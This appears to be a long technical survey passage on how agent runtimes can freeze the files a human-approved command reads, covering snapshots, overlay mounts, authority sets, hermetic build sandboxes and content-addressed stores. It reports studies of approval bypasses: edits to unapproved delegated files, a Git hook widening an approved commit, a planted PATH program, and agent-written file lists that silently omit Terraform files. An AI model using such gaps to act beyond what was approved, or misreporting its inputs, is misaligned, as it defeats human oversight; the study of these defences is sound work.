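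Wang and Zheng criticize agent frameworks for falling back on stashing, temporary directories and container clones, which don't capture everything a command such as `npm install` changes. In *TimeTravelContainer*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that a worktree duplicates files on disk whether or not the run will change them, and that Git works best with text, while many projects depend on large binary files.

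Git also reads files one at a time as it adds them, so a commit that a runtime makes automatically from a busy folder can be torn in the same way as a set of clones. A commit that a person made earlier is much less likely than any snapshot to contain half an edit, because its author chose to put that script and that configuration together. For a deployment, running from an existing commit is probably best whenever the commit contains everything the script needs.

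### Why an overlay mount does not freeze the files beneath it

An *overlay filesystem* combines two directories into one view. The lower directory holds the existing files and the upper one starts empty. Brown explains in *Overlay Filesystem*, the Linux kernel's documentation for this feature, that reading a file in the lower directory uses the lower copy directly. Opening it for writing first copies the entire file to the upper directory, and from then on the view shows that copy. Deleting a file puts a marker in the upper directory that hides the lower copy. None of these operations changes the lower directory, which is why containers use overlays to share one set of system files.

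Mounting an overlay over the working tree when the agent asks for approval keeps the run's writes out of the tree, but it doesn't freeze the files that the run reads. If a file hasn't been written through the overlay, the upper directory has no copy of it, and reads go to the lower directory, which is the live working tree. For example, if the runtime mounts the overlay at 14:00:00 and a colleague edits deploy.sh in the working tree at 14:00:20, a shell that opens deploy.sh through the overlay at 14:00:41 gets the colleague's new version.

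Brown's documentation says that changes to the underlying directories are "not allowed" while the overlay is mounted, but the kernel doesn't prevent them. If they happen, the result is undefined, except that the system won't crash or deadlock. The run might see the old text, the new text, or a folder listing that doesn't match the files, so a runtime can't guarantee that the inputs stay frozen.

The overlay can detect some of these changes in files that fs-verity protects. When it copies only a file's metadata, such as its permissions, to the upper directory, it can store the file's digest there too. If someone later replaces the file in the lower directory, opening it produces an error. This recheck suits a store of finished files much better than a folder where people are working, because fs-verity makes files permanently read-only.

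Wang and Zheng's filesystem, BranchFS, makes the parent directory read-only as long as any branch of it exists. This keeps the branch's view stable, but it has the same drawback as any other lock on the original.

| Mechanism | What one operation captures | Do all files come from one instant? | Uncommitted and untracked files |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICLONE on Btrfs or XFS | One file | No, unless a second pass finds no changes | Yes |
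| `clonefile` on a folder, APFS | A folder and its contents | Yes according to Elliott, but the manual doesn't promise it | Yes |
| Btrfs snapshot | One subvolume, without nested ones | Yes | Yes |
| ZFS snapshot | A dataset, and those beneath it if requested | Yes | Yes |
| Overlay on the live folder | Nothing, until the run writes to a file | No | Visible, but still changing |
| Git commit | The files that someone added | Not if files change while Git reads them | Only if someone adds them |

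An overlay becomes useful when its lower directory is a snapshot. The lower files then don't change, as the kernel documentation requires, and the run can write anywhere in the overlay.

### Data that has not reached the disk

When a colleague saves deploy.sh, the new text first goes into the *page cache*, where the kernel keeps the contents of recently used files in memory. The kernel writes the text to disk some seconds later, so a snapshot of only what was on disk could miss a save that the developer had already seen. Btrfs avoids this by writing out the subvolume's pending data before it takes the snapshot, which can take a while if a build has just produced a lot of output. ZFS defines its snapshots to include completed writes.

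A snapshot can also waste memory. Linux caches file contents separately for each file, even when two files share their blocks on disk, so the same library can be in memory twice after a snapshot. Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) point this out in their paper on *TClone*, a system that duplicates a whole running desktop so that agents can try things out in separate branches.

TClone therefore shares the cache as well. It briefly stops every process in the desktop's container, records their state, takes a snapshot of the files, and lets the processes continue. The original's cached pages become a read-only layer. When a program in the branch reads a file, the kernel looks first in the branch's own cache, then in the read-only layers, and finally on the disk. Writing to a shared page creates a private copy of it.

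TClone adds a page to the shared layer only when a branch requests it, and by then the original may have changed the file. Caching the page after such an edit would bring the new text into a branch that should contain the old. To prevent this, TClone checks with the filesystem whether the original and the branch still share the block behind the page. If they don't, it leaves the page out and the branch reads its own block from the disk. Without that check, the program could read a mixture of old and new text from memory even if the disk snapshot were correct. Huang and colleagues designed TClone for rollback and parallel attempts and measured its speed, so their experiments don't test whether it would keep an approved input unchanged when someone tries to change it.

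A filesystem snapshot doesn't include unsaved text in a developer's editor, so the run can use an older version of a line than the one the editor shows. Duplicating the running processes, as TClone does, would also copy the unsaved text, but only in the editor's memory, where deploy.sh can't read it.

Databases are a more common problem. A running database often keeps recent changes in a log file and moves them to its main file later, so neither file is complete without the other. If a tool copies the main file first and the log a moment later, the database may not be able to combine them. An atomic snapshot captures both files as they would be after a power failure, and most databases can repair that state when they start. But the repair normally writes to the files, and it fails if the main file and log are in separate subvolumes that the runtime captured at different moments. Stopping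 the database briefly, or using its own backup command, avoids the need for repair.

### Running from the snapshot at the original path

The runtime now has a read-only snapshot in, say, `/frozen/41`, and the project lives in `/home/dana/site`. Starting the script in `/frozen/41` would work for relative paths such as `./lib.sh`. But if deploy.sh contains the line `. /home/dana/site/lib.sh`, which loads a helper by its full path, the shell would read the live helper. Symbolic links that contain a full path cause the same problem, as do Python virtual environments, whose commands record the folder where the environment was created.

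Linux can make the snapshot appear at the original path for one process and its children only. Each process belongs to a *mount namespace*, which determines which filesystems appear at which paths. In a private namespace, a program can mount something over `/home/dana/site`, and everyone else still sees the working tree there. The whole sequence would be:

1. Before showing the request, the runtime takes the snapshot and fills the approval window from `/frozen/41`.
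2. After the developer clicks "allow", it starts a new process in a private mount namespace.
3. That process mounts an overlay at `/home/dana/site`, with `/frozen/41` as the lower directory and an empty folder such as `/out/41` as the upper one.
4. It changes into `/home/dana/site` again and runs `sh ./deploy.sh`.

The last step is needed even if the process is already in that folder, because a process that entered the folder before the mount stays in the live directory underneath. Without the second change of directory, `./deploy.sh` would still refer to the live script.

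If the script only reads the project, the runtime can leave out the upper directory, which makes the view read-only. But most build and deployment scripts write something, such as a log, a cache or a folder of compiled pages. The overlay puts these files in `/out/41` and leaves the snapshot as the developer approved it. The run can overwrite its own inputs in its private view, but that is part of what the approved script does.

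Wang and Zheng use a similar arrangement to keep agents apart, giving each agent its own mount namespace in which its branch appears as the workspace. They list a limitation that applies to any design of this kind. The snapshot covers only the project folder, so if a link in the project points to an absolute path outside it, for example from `deploy.conf` to a file in `/etc`, the run follows the link to a live file.

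The new process can also inherit files that its parent had already opened, and these still refer to the live versions. Wang and Zheng's proposed Linux system call, `branch()`, has an option that closes all inherited files, so the process has to open them again in its own view. A runtime can do the same without the new call by closing the files before it starts the shell. Wang and Zheng also write that mounting an overlay requires administrator rights, but Brown documents an option for mounting one without them, so the requirement depends on the kernel and how the machine is set up.

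### When a user-space kernel provides the files

TimeTravelContainer, from Guo and colleagues at NVIDIA, does all this without mounting anything. It builds on gVisor, a Google program that imitates the Linux kernel inside an ordinary process. When an application in the container opens a file, gVisor intercepts and answers the system call, so it controls what the application reads from `/home/dana/site/deploy.sh`. Each branch of the container gets its own file tree, and the branches share files that none of them has modified. When a branch first writes to a file, TimeTravelContainer makes a private copy, cloning the file's blocks if the host's filesystem supports that and copying the whole file otherwise.

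This needs no administrator rights or changes to the host's kernel, and it runs on Macs and, through Microsoft's Linux layer, on Windows. That is a serious advantage over Btrfs or ZFS for a runtime that has to work on whatever laptop the developer owns.

Guo and colleagues describe isolation between branches, with the programs that write to the files running inside the container. If someone's editor runs outside the container and changes a file that the branches share, there is probably no separate copy of the old version, just as with an overlay on a live folder. A runtime could avoid this by starting the container from a snapshot or by keeping all editing inside it.

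TimeTravelContainer and TClone also copy the running processes, which is a disadvantage for approvals. A background program copied from the agent's container could rewrite deploy.sh in the branch after the developer has read it. TimeTravelContainer can pause a branch, stopping all its threads and keeping its memory, so the files would not change while the request is open. But the background programs would resume when the approved command runs. The runtime would have to end them first, or take only the file tree from the branch and run the script in a container with no other processes.

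## Which files have to be in the frozen copy?

The frozen copy has to include the files that determine what the run does. Copying only deploy.sh leaves some of them out, while copying the whole project folder adds thousands of files that the script never opens. Even a runtime that copies everything has to identify the files that matter so it can show them to the developer, who can't read a whole project.

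The frozen copy can need files well beyond the approved one, as deployments with Terraform show. Terraform is a program that creates cloud resources, such as servers and storage, from descriptions in text files. Hossen gives the example of `deploy.yml`, a workflow file that lists commands for an automation service to run. Its main command, `terraform apply`, reads the files in a folder called `terraform`. One of those files loads a second folder, `modules/iam`, which sets the cloud permissions of the deployed service.

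A person approves `deploy.yml`, and the approval stores the file's path and digest. Before the run starts, someone adds a statement to `terraform/modules/iam/main.tf` that lets the service write to a storage bucket. The runtime hashes `deploy.yml` again, finds the same digest and starts the run, which grants a permission that nobody approved. Freezing only `deploy.yml` would not have prevented this, because the command would still have read the live module.

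### Sound and exact approvals

Hossen calls the file that a person sees the *entrypoint* and the files it leads to *delegated files*. Let R be the state of a repository and t a task, meaning a command or workflow with its parameters. The *authority set* A(R, t) contains the files in R that a run of t is configured to read. These are the entrypoint e and every file reached by following references from it, such as a script it calls or a module it loads. A particular run may read only some of these files.

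An approval *binds* a file if it records the file's digest, which lets a later check detect changes to the file. Let S be the set of files an approval binds.

- The approval is *sound* if S ⊇ A(R, t), which means that it binds every file the run is configured to read. None of those files can then change without the check failing.
- The approval is *exact* if S = A(R, t), which means that it is sound and binds nothing else. Only an edit to a file that the run reads can then void it.

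Binding deploy.yml alone is sound only if the workflow leads to no other file, so that A(R, t) = {e}. Binding a whole Git commit is sound for every task, but it is exact only if the run reads the entire repository.

Soundness also requires the approval to guard against added files. Terraform loads every configuration file in a module's folder, so someone could add a new file there without touching any file that the approval binds. For a tool like this, the approval has to bind the names and digests of everything in the folder. A frozen copy already meets this condition, because a file added later to the live folder doesn't appear in the copy.

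These definitions cover only files in the repository. Hossen leaves package registries, secrets, cloud data and the machine that executes the workflow to other controls. An approval can therefore be sound under these definitions even if the run reads something that changed after the approval.

### How often do only the delegated files change?

To find cases to measure, Hossen searched GitHub for workflows, policies and similar files that lead to other files, then listed the authority set of each by following its references. This was hard even for a careful reader. After every reference was checked, 8 of the 30 draft lists were unchanged and 12 had been corrected. Hossen dropped the other 10, seven of them because the list couldn't be completed. The remaining 20 repositories had authority sets of 2 to 44 files, with a median of 5.

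Hossen then checked up to 500 commits from each repository, 5,251 in total, and counted those that changed a file in the authority set.

| What the approved file leads to | Commits studied | Commits that changed a file the run reads | Of these, approved file unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud roles and access rules | 1,571 | 102 | 56 |
| Settings and templates for a release | 1,054 | 184 | 145 |
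| Build definitions and release lists | 727 | 81 | 46 |
| Data and modules behind a policy | 1,034 | 20 | 7 |
| Workflow files that a generator writes | 588 | 24 | 1 |
| Workflow steps stored elsewhere in the repository | 277 | 131 | 41 |
| Total | 5,251 | 542 | 296 |

In 296 of the 542 commits (54.6%), the approved file stayed the same, so checking its digest would have detected no change. These commits came from ordinary development in 15 of the 20 repositories.

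That percentage is uncertain because the sample is small. Hossen's 95% interval, calculated by repeatedly redrawing the repositories at random, runs from 35.6% to 70.6%. Three repositories account for 203 of the 296 commits, including 130 from one that deploys with Terraform. Without that one, the percentage falls to 43.6%. Among the 13 repositories with at least ten relevant commits, it ranges from 0% to 92%. Hossen chose only approved files that lead to others, so the study can't show how common such files are.

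The study also counts commits, so it doesn't measure how often files were edited while someone was deciding. An edit to one of five files is unlikely during the forty seconds a request is on the screen. But a standing approval for a deployment can last for weeks, and in an active project someone will probably edit at least one of the files in that time.

Three demonstrations show how small such an edit can be. In the first, Hossen built a gate that approves a workflow, which runs a script that reads policy.json. After an edit to policy.json, the gate that checked only the workflow ran the command, which now reported "admin" among the permissions it deployed. The gate that checked all three files blocked it. The second demonstration gave a role in a public project's Terraform files permission to write to a storage bucket, much as in the example above. The third changed a single digit in another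 project's settings, which reduced the human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. In the second and third, the check of the approved file passed, but the check of the full set failed. Hossen worked on local copies and deployed nothing to the cloud.

### Can the agent list the files itself?

An agent has often read much of the project before it asks to run something, so a runtime might ask it which files the run depends on. Hossen tested this approach in June 2026 with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI on four tasks: a Terraform deployment, a deployment with Helm (a tool that installs software on a cluster of servers), a policy decision, and a control task that depends on a single file. Each agent did each task eight times, starting from the same files and prompt, and each time produced a digest over the set of files it considered relevant. Hossen excluded two runs in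 which the agent had found an earlier answer list, leaving 62 records.

The records covered every file in the audited set in 59 of the 62 runs, and the digest was correct in 61. Only 24 records matched the set exactly, because the agents often included whole folders. That number rises to 40 if the entire folder that Helm loads counts as the correct set for the Helm task.

The 16 Terraform runs, however, produced five different sets. Codex bound the correct 43 files every time, but Claude Code bound four different sets in its eight runs. Two of those contained five workflow files and none of the 42 Terraform files, although their summaries mentioned Terraform. Both records had a valid form and a correct digest, so a runtime that relied on them would have accepted any change to the Terraform files. The third record that failed to cover its set had a formatting error that a check would have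 caught.

Both of the dangerous records, out of 62 in total, came from the same agent on the same deployment, where they made up a quarter of its runs. Hossen ran one of the models with its reasoning effort set to none, so better settings might help. Asking the agents whether one file was enough didn't work either. They said no in 44 of 48 runs on tasks that needed more files, but also in 15 of 16 runs on the task that needed only one.

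Hossen concludes that the runtime should compute the digest itself, treat the agent's list of files as a proposal, and compare that list with a source the runtime can verify.

### Hooks, PATH and programs are inputs too

A list made by following references from the approved file can miss files that the command uses without naming them. For example, Git runs small programs called *hooks* at certain points if the project has them. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested what happens when an approved `git commit` triggers a hook.

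Wang gave Claude Code an ordinary programming task 20 times in a project that had an edited notes file and a hook that runs `git add -A` before every commit, adding all changed files to the commit. The approval covered exactly `git commit -m "wip"` and didn't mention the notes file. The notes ended up in the commit in 9 runs (45%, with a 95% interval of 25.8% to 65.8%).

The 45% figure understates the hook's effect because it mostly reflects how often the agent typed the approved command. In ten of the other runs, the agent tried a narrower commit that didn't match the approval, and the runtime refused it. In the last run, the agent didn't try to commit. The hook added the notes to every commit that went through. The study is a working draft, and its setting was artificial. Wang planted the hook, tested one runtime, and found that summaries of earlier sessions had leaked into later runs.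 But this way of widening a commit depends on how Git works, so it is believable without a large sample.

Wang then tested a defence called Approval Token. When an approval is granted, a separate program computes a keyed digest of seven fields: the person who approved, the agent, the session, the tool, the command's arguments, the scope of the approval and its expiry time. Before each call, it checks that these fields still match. When Wang replayed the recorded runs through this check, the number of widened commits fell from nine to eight, which is not a significant difference (p = 1). The one commit it stopped had `&& git status` added to the approved command. In the other eight, the agent ran exactly the approved text, so all seven fields matched, and the hook widened the commit. The token did stop all 18 cases in which another agent reused an approval.

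A frozen copy of the project would not have stopped the hook either, because the hook was there before the approval. Wang points out that comparing the environment before and after approval would also have found no difference. Wang suggests inspecting hooks and build scripts at the time of approval, but didn't test this. A runtime that counts hooks as inputs can at least show them to the developer along with the command.

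By default, Git keeps hooks in `.git/hooks`, which is inside the project folder but outside any commit, so a Btrfs snapshot of the folder includes them but a checkout of a commit doesn't. The developer's personal configuration can also point Git to hooks somewhere else, which neither the snapshot nor the checkout would capture.

Even the program a command names can change. When a command contains only a name such as `cat`, which prints a file, the shell looks for a program of that name in the folders listed in the PATH variable. Wang put a different program called `cat` in a folder near the front of the list. In all 20 runs, it wrote to a settings file when the agent used the approved read command. The replay of Approval Token didn't include this case, but the token records the command's text, not the program the shell finds.

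Running `sh ./deploy.sh` also relies on PATH to find the shell and any programs the script calls without a full path, such as `npm` or `terraform`. The runtime should resolve these names when it captures the inputs, then start the run with a fixed PATH. Copying the whole operating system for each approval would be excessive. A reasonable rule, which extends OpenClaw's check on the program that runs a script, is to copy or hash any programs the agent's account can change and accept the rest as they are.

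Other environment variables can matter just as much, such as one that might determine whether deploy.sh uploads to the test server or the public one. The variables are small enough to copy in full, which avoids having to work out which ones the command uses. *A model and framework for reliable build systems* (2012) explains that watching a process's requests to the operating system doesn't reveal this, because a new process receives all its variables as one block. A runtime can instead start the command with only a short list of declared variables. Since variables often contain passwords, the runtime should store the copy as carefully as the passwords themselves and hide the values in the approval window.

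Installing packages can cause similar surprises. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe an approved installation command in the Vite project that also ran a script after the installation. They compared 111 approval records with what the commands did, using six broad kinds of effect, such as writing files or using the network. Forty of the records left out at least one observed effect. Adding general knowledge of what each command does reduced this to 17, and adding the project's configuration reduced it to 13. In a separate test, they predicted the effects of 17 workflows from project files before running them. They got the full set right in 13 cases, compared with 9 when they used only the command. These predictions don't identify the files a run will read, but they suggest that much of what an approver needs to know is already in the project before the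 run.

### Where the list can come from

Some tools can report their own inputs. With the `-MD` option, the C compiler gcc lists the source files it used, and the build-tracking system in *OmniBOR* (2024) adds this option to compiler commands to collect their inputs. Terraform can save a *plan*, which records the proposed changes and contains the configuration used to produce them.

A tool's report may still leave out files that the run needs. *Running Terraform in automation*, a guide by Terraform's developer, HashiCorp, recommends archiving the entire working directory after planning, including the `.terraform` folder created during setup. It also recommends unpacking the archive at the same absolute path, because a saved plan can contain absolute paths to modules and data files. In *Terraform, artifacts, and an incremental build pool*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a commenter explains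 that Terraform evaluates such local files again when it applies the plan and stops if the result differs. This check covers only what Terraform reads, not the script that calls Terraform.

Another source is a manifest, a list that the project's developers keep in the repository and review like any other file. The runtime can freeze everything on the list without running anything first. But people forget to update lists. Build tools also rely on lists of inputs, and research on software builds has documented this problem for years. *Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* (2024) distinguishes missing entries, which the build uses but the list lacks, from redundant ones. A list written in advance from the source code also can't include inputs that the build creates as it runs.

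Hashing the manifest doesn't solve this problem. If the manifest omits something, the hash only authenticates an incomplete statement, as Zhu and Wang (2026) note in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*. They examined 549 public agent skills. Of the 526 that came with additional files, only 21 mentioned every file by its exact path, and none of the skills declared its dependencies in the header of its main file. In 67 skills, links led outside the skill's own folder. This was a text search, so a skill that refers to a whole folder counts as not naming the files in it. The results still suggest that a runtime can't rely on skills to include ready-made manifests.

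The simplest way to choose the files is a rule such as "everything in `terraform` and `scripts`". It needs no support from the tool and includes new files automatically, but it misses relevant files outside those folders. In two of the three multi-file tasks that Hossen gave to the agents, one file in the authority set was outside the folders that held the others, so a rule would have had to name it separately.

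The runtime can also trace a trial run and record which files it opens. This would catch `lib.sh` and the Git hook without anyone listing them, but some tracing methods miss files. *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies* (2020) describes a build system that records file access by substituting its own version of a standard library. On Linux, this method misses programs that make system calls directly. Programs written in Go, such as Terraform, typically do this, so the trace could miss every file in `modules/iam`. The build tool in *LaForge* (2021) catches these programs' file access by also using the kernel's debugging interface, which is slower. It traces every run because inputs can differ between runs.

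Tracing is hard to use for approvals mainly because the trial run has to happen before the developer decides. Running deploy.sh with the network switched off is safe, but the script will probably stop at the first upload, before it opens the files it reads later. A trace of the previous approved run would cover more of the script, but it could miss a file that has become relevant since then. The trace also has to include files that the script looked for and didn't find. If deploy.sh reads `override.conf` only when that file exists, someone can change the run by creating it.

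A variation is to remove one input at a time and see whether the task still works. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with the permissions requested in a project's instructions for agents. It runs the task in a sandbox without one permission and considers that permission unnecessary if the results still pass the tests. With files, this would take one trial per file, and the tests could pass even if removing the file changed the result. For example, a deployment without its configuration file might succeed but use a default server.

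| Source of the list | What it can miss | Unneeded files it adds | Available before approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Anything, and it can vary between runs | Often whole folders | Yes |
| The tool's own report | Files that other programs in the run read | Few | For some tools |
| A reviewed manifest | Files that nobody listed | Outdated entries | Yes |
| A folder rule | Files in other folders | Everything unrelated in the folder | Yes |
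| A traced trial run | Files that only the real run opens | Few | Only if a trial is safe |
| The whole project folder | Files outside the project | Most of the project | Yes |

If the list omits a file, the run silently reads the live version of it, whether the runtime rechecks the listed files or freezes them. Only a sandbox that blocks undeclared reads makes the run fail, so the developer learns that the list is incomplete.

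### Is it harmful to include too much?

Including unnecessary files is a problem if the system rechecks them before acting. If an approval binds the whole repository, every commit voids it, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation. In the 20 repositories that Hossen studied, that would have meant 5,251 new requests instead of 542. People who get about nine unnecessary requests for each useful one will probably stop reading them. Zhu and Wang accept extra requests and refusals in their design, which checks a skill's dependencies again before each protected operation. They argue that these are the only harm an unnecessary dependency does, whereas a missing one makes the approval unsafe.

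Extra files cause far fewer problems in a frozen copy, because later edits don't stop the run. The runtime can therefore use a list that includes every file the action depends on, without trying to make it exact. This is a big practical advantage, because finding the exact set was the hard part of both the human audit and the agent test. Of the 59 agent records that covered the audited files, 35 also contained extra ones, which would have been harmless in a frozen copy. Copying the whole project, along with hooks, environment variables and writable programs from outside it, seems the best default for a single approved run.

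Including extra files in the frozen copy can still cause problems when the run is supposed to update them. By default, Terraform keeps its record of the resources it has created in a file in the working directory. If a frozen run creates a server and writes the updated record to a private layer that the runtime then discards, the next run won't find the server in its record and will try to create it again. Similarly, an approved `git commit` would put the new commit in the private layer instead of the developer's repository. The runtime has to copy such results back to the live project and check that nobody else has changed the same files in the meantime. A copy of the whole project also includes any passwords stored there, so each saved snapshot has to be protected and eventually deleted.

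Even with freezing, a standing approval for future runs needs a precise list of files, because there is no snapshot yet to pin the approval to. The rule can instead tie the approval to the authority set and require a new approval when that set changes. In Hossen's data, this would happen on about one commit in ten, but the rate varies from 20 in 1,034 commits for policies to 131 in 277 for workflow steps stored elsewhere in the repository.

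One in ten may be too low for projects that publish their own code. Hossen's sets follow explicit references, and the five packaging cases have only 18 files in total, which seems too few to include the packaged source code. If a standing approval for deploy.sh covered the website's pages as well as the script, every edit to a page would void it. To avoid this, a developer has to let some inputs, such as the text of the pages, change without another approval request.

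A standing approval can still use a frozen copy for each run. When the agent invokes the rule, the runtime takes a new snapshot, compares the authority set inside it with the approved digests, and runs the command from that snapshot if they match. The precise list determines when to ask for approval again, and the snapshot keeps the files from changing after the comparison.

The reviewer also needs a precise list. Suppose an agent widens the permissions in `modules/iam` just before it asks to run the deployment, and the runtime freezes the whole repository but shows the developer only `deploy.yml`. The copy is sound in Hossen's sense, but the approval covers a permission the developer never saw.

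The runtime could copy a broad list of files and display a narrower one. In the Terraform project from Hossen's second demonstration, the narrower list would still have 44 files, which few people would read for a routine deployment. After the first approved run, the runtime could show only what has changed in the authority set since that run. In this case, the developer would see the line that adds the new permission. The first approval has no earlier copy to compare with, so someone has to read all 44 files once.

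## How do hermetic sandboxes and content-addressed stores keep unapproved inputs out?

A *hermetic sandbox* is an isolated environment in which a command can read only its declared inputs. If nobody declared lib.sh, deploy.sh can't read the live copy, and the deployment stops with an error.

Hermetic sandboxes come from build systems, the programs that turn source code into finished software. A large build has thousands of steps, and most give the same result as the day before, so the build system saves each step's output and reuses it until one of the step's inputs changes. If a compiler reads a file that nobody declared as an input, the build system doesn't repeat the step when that file changes, and the developer gets a program built from the old text. The documentation of Bazel, Google's open-source build tool, gives this as a reason for sandboxing.

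Reuse also requires the same inputs to produce the same output every time. VirtusLab's *2.3 Hermeticity & Sandboxing*, part of a guide to Bazel, treats this as separate from control over inputs, which is what an approval mainly needs. A deployment must not read files that the runtime never captured, but it doesn't have to produce identical bytes twice.

If an optional file such as `override.conf` is missing from the sandbox, the script skips it and may deploy with the wrong settings. The runtime can catch this by checking whether the live project has any file the script looked for but didn't find.

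### One digest for a whole folder

The Remote Execution API is an open protocol that Bazel and other build tools use to run steps on other machines. It keeps everything in a *content-addressed store*, where programs look up each item by the digest of its content. Nobody can change an item's content and keep its address without breaking the hash function.

The unit of work is an *action*, a small record that the API's definition on pkg.go.dev (2024) describes as capturing everything required to reproduce an execution. It contains the digests of the command and the *input root*, the top folder of the files the command gets. It can also contain a time limit, machine requirements, and a flag that forbids reuse of the result.

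The store holds a record for each folder as well as for each file, and the digest of a folder's record serves as the folder's digest. The record lists the name and digest of each file in the folder and marks the executable ones. It also lists the name of each subfolder and the digest of that subfolder's record. This structure is a *Merkle tree*.

Suppose `deploy.sh` reads the server's address from `deploy.conf` and loads its upload commands from `lib/upload.sh`. A colleague then changes one line of `lib/upload.sh`. The digests in the table are invented and shortened to four characters.

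| Item in the store | Content before the edit | Digest before | Digest after |
|---|---|---|---|
| lib/upload.sh | The upload commands | 5e1b | b203 |
| Folder `lib` | upload.sh: 5e1b | 3d77 | 0f9e |
| deploy.conf | The server's address | 90c2 | 90c2 |
| deploy.sh | The main script | a41f | a41f |
| Root folder | deploy.conf: 90c2, deploy.sh: a41f, lib: 3d77 | e8b0 | 6c54 |
| Command | `sh ./deploy.sh` and its environment variables | 77aa | 77aa |
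| Action | Command: 77aa, input root: e8b0, time limit: 10 minutes | c19d | f2a8 |

The edit changes the digest of `lib/upload.sh`. The record for `lib` contains that digest, so it changes too, and so do the root folder and the action. The other three items don't change. Adding a file to `lib` would also change the folder records, so this structure covers tools like Terraform that load every file in a folder.

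The store now holds both versions, and the second added only four new items. VirtusLab's *6.3.7 Remote Execution Storage* explains that the client can check which digests the store lacks and upload only those.

A *worker*, the machine that executes actions, can check everything starting from the single digest c19d. It fetches the action record and checks that its hash is c19d. The record contains the root folder's digest, e8b0, so the worker can check that folder next, then each file and subfolder listed there. If someone has altered any item, its hash no longer matches the digest used to fetch it.

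### Approving an action digest

An agent runtime could use the same records for an approval:

1. When the agent asks to run deploy.sh, the runtime takes an atomic snapshot of the project and uploads the files, folder records, command and action to the store.
2. It fills the approval window from the stored files.
3. The developer clicks "allow", and the runtime records an approval for c19d.
4. The runtime sends c19d to a worker, which fetches the items, checks them, lays them out as a folder and runs the command there.

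The snapshot comes first because the client hashes files one at a time, and an edit partway through could otherwise produce a tree that mixes files from different moments. The API already sets the rest of the order. Its definition, as copied in Rust Digger's *remote_execution.proto*, requires the client to upload all inputs, the command and the action before requesting execution by digest. jmmv.dev's *Bazel remote execution* (2025), by a former Google engineer, calls the resulting separation the key insight of remote execution. Once an action has entered the system, neither Bazel nor the machine it runs on can tamper with it. In the table's example, the colleague's edit creates f2a8 and leaves c19d unchanged.

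If an item is missing from the store, the worker doesn't look for the live file instead. In the older version of the API defined in Fuchsia's *remote_execution.proto*, the server returns a failure that lists the digest of each missing item.

Some conventions that suit compiling would cause problems for deployments. By default, the server may return the saved result when an action is repeated. Suppose a team deploys version A on Monday and version B on Tuesday, finds a fault in B, and approves A again. If nothing else has changed, the action has the same digest as on Monday, so the server could report success without running anything, and B would stay online. To prevent this, the runtime has to set the flag that forbids reuse. The API also lets a server tell clients to retry after an error, which is harmless when compiling a file but could run a deployment twice. So the runtime still has to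 mark each approval as used, as Kumar's scheme does.

The action digest also leaves out who made the request and when the approval expires. According to a comment in Bazel's *remote_protocol.proto*, an early version of the protocol, developers should keep anything that doesn't affect the result out of the record. That makes sense for reusing results, but it means c19d is the same digest whoever requests the deployment. The runtime therefore has to store the requester and expiry time with the approval.

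Putting the server's password in the command record leaves a readable copy in the store, but giving it to the worker separately means the digest doesn't cover it. Passing it separately seems better, because a changed password will usually make the upload fail rather than do something else.

### Bazel's local sandbox hides files but does not freeze them

By default, Bazel runs steps on the developer's own machine. For each step, it creates a folder with only the declared inputs. According to Bazel's documentation, the basic sandbox fills that folder with symbolic links to the original source files rather than copies. If a colleague edits deploy.sh after the folder is created, the shell reads the new text.

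Bazel's sandbox also hides files only partially. It stops a step from finding undeclared files by relative path, but according to the documentation, processes can still read every file on the machine, so a step can reach the live version of a file by its full path. The stronger Linux sandbox makes the rest of the machine read-only and can optionally block the network, but it doesn't restrict reading.

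If the operating system can't provide the stronger sandbox, as in an ordinary Docker container, Bazel silently uses the basic one. Users can avoid this by requesting a sandbox by name, which makes Bazel stop with an error if that sandbox isn't available. An approval system should always stop in this way. OpenClaw's second March flaw also came from skipping a protection that didn't apply and running the command anyway.

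Bazel's developers have dealt with edits during a build, but only to protect saved results. *Prevent broken cache entries on concurrent file changes* explains that if someone edits a file while a local step runs, Bazel can't determine which version the tool read. The tool may have read both. Hashing the file before and after the step may miss the edit, since someone could change the file back before the second hash.

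Bazel's guard checks each input's *ctime* before uploading the result to a shared cache. Linux updates this timestamp whenever a file's content or metadata changes, and ordinary programs can't set it. The original change switched the guard on by default, but Bazel's current page on remote caching describes it as an option that will become the default in a future release. Keeping a bad result out of the cache solves the problem for a compiled file, but it comes too late for a deployment because the site is already online.

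Bazel's *Implement Hermetic sandbox with support for hardlinks* describes an experimental option that goes further, a Linux sandbox that starts without the machine's files and adds only the inputs and the folders that a user has listed. This hides the machine's other files, but the inputs can still change because they appear as *hard links*, which are additional names for the same file. If an editor overwrites deploy.sh in place, the text in the sandbox changes too.

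After the step, Bazel compares each input's identity and modification time with what it recorded earlier and reports an error if they differ. It can't use ctime because creating a hard link changes a file's ctime. Since programs can set modification times, the check is better at catching accidental changes than tampering, and it has the same timing problem as the cache guard. When the sandbox is on another filesystem, hard links don't work, so Bazel copies the inputs instead, which is better for an approval than linking them.

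Freezing inputs this way doesn't require a second machine. BuildStream, a build tool from the Apache Software Foundation, can run a step locally in a sandbox whose files come straight from a content-addressed store. It uses FUSE, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program act as a filesystem, so it doesn't have to copy or link the whole input folder first. According to its documentation, this sandbox still leaks some details of the host machine.

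### What Nix's file names guarantee

Nix is a package manager that also builds software. On Linux, it both hides other files from a build and freezes the build's inputs. It keeps packages and their sources in one read-only folder, `/nix/store`. Before building a project, Nix copies the project's source files there, and the build reads only the copy. Nix reads the files one at a time, so an edit during copying can produce a copy that mixes old and new content.

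According to the blog post *the build sandbox*, a Nix build on Linux runs under a separate account, without the user's home folder, PATH, network or `/etc`. In the store, it can see only its declared inputs, mounted read-only. On macOS, Nix leaves this sandbox off by default.

| Design | Can the run read undeclared files on the developer's machine? | Can a later edit to a declared file reach the run? |
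|---|---|---|
| Bazel's usual Linux sandbox | Yes, by full path | Yes |
| Bazel's experimental hermetic sandbox | Only in folders that a user has listed | Yes, if the editor overwrites the file in place |
| Bazel with remote execution | No | No |
| Nix on Linux | No | No |
| Btrfs snapshot mounted over the project | Yes, outside the project | No |

Every item in the Nix store has a path that contains a hash. For copied source files, Nix computes the hash from the content, so the path always refers to the same bytes. For most build results, however, Nix computes the hash from the build instructions and their inputs, before the build runs.

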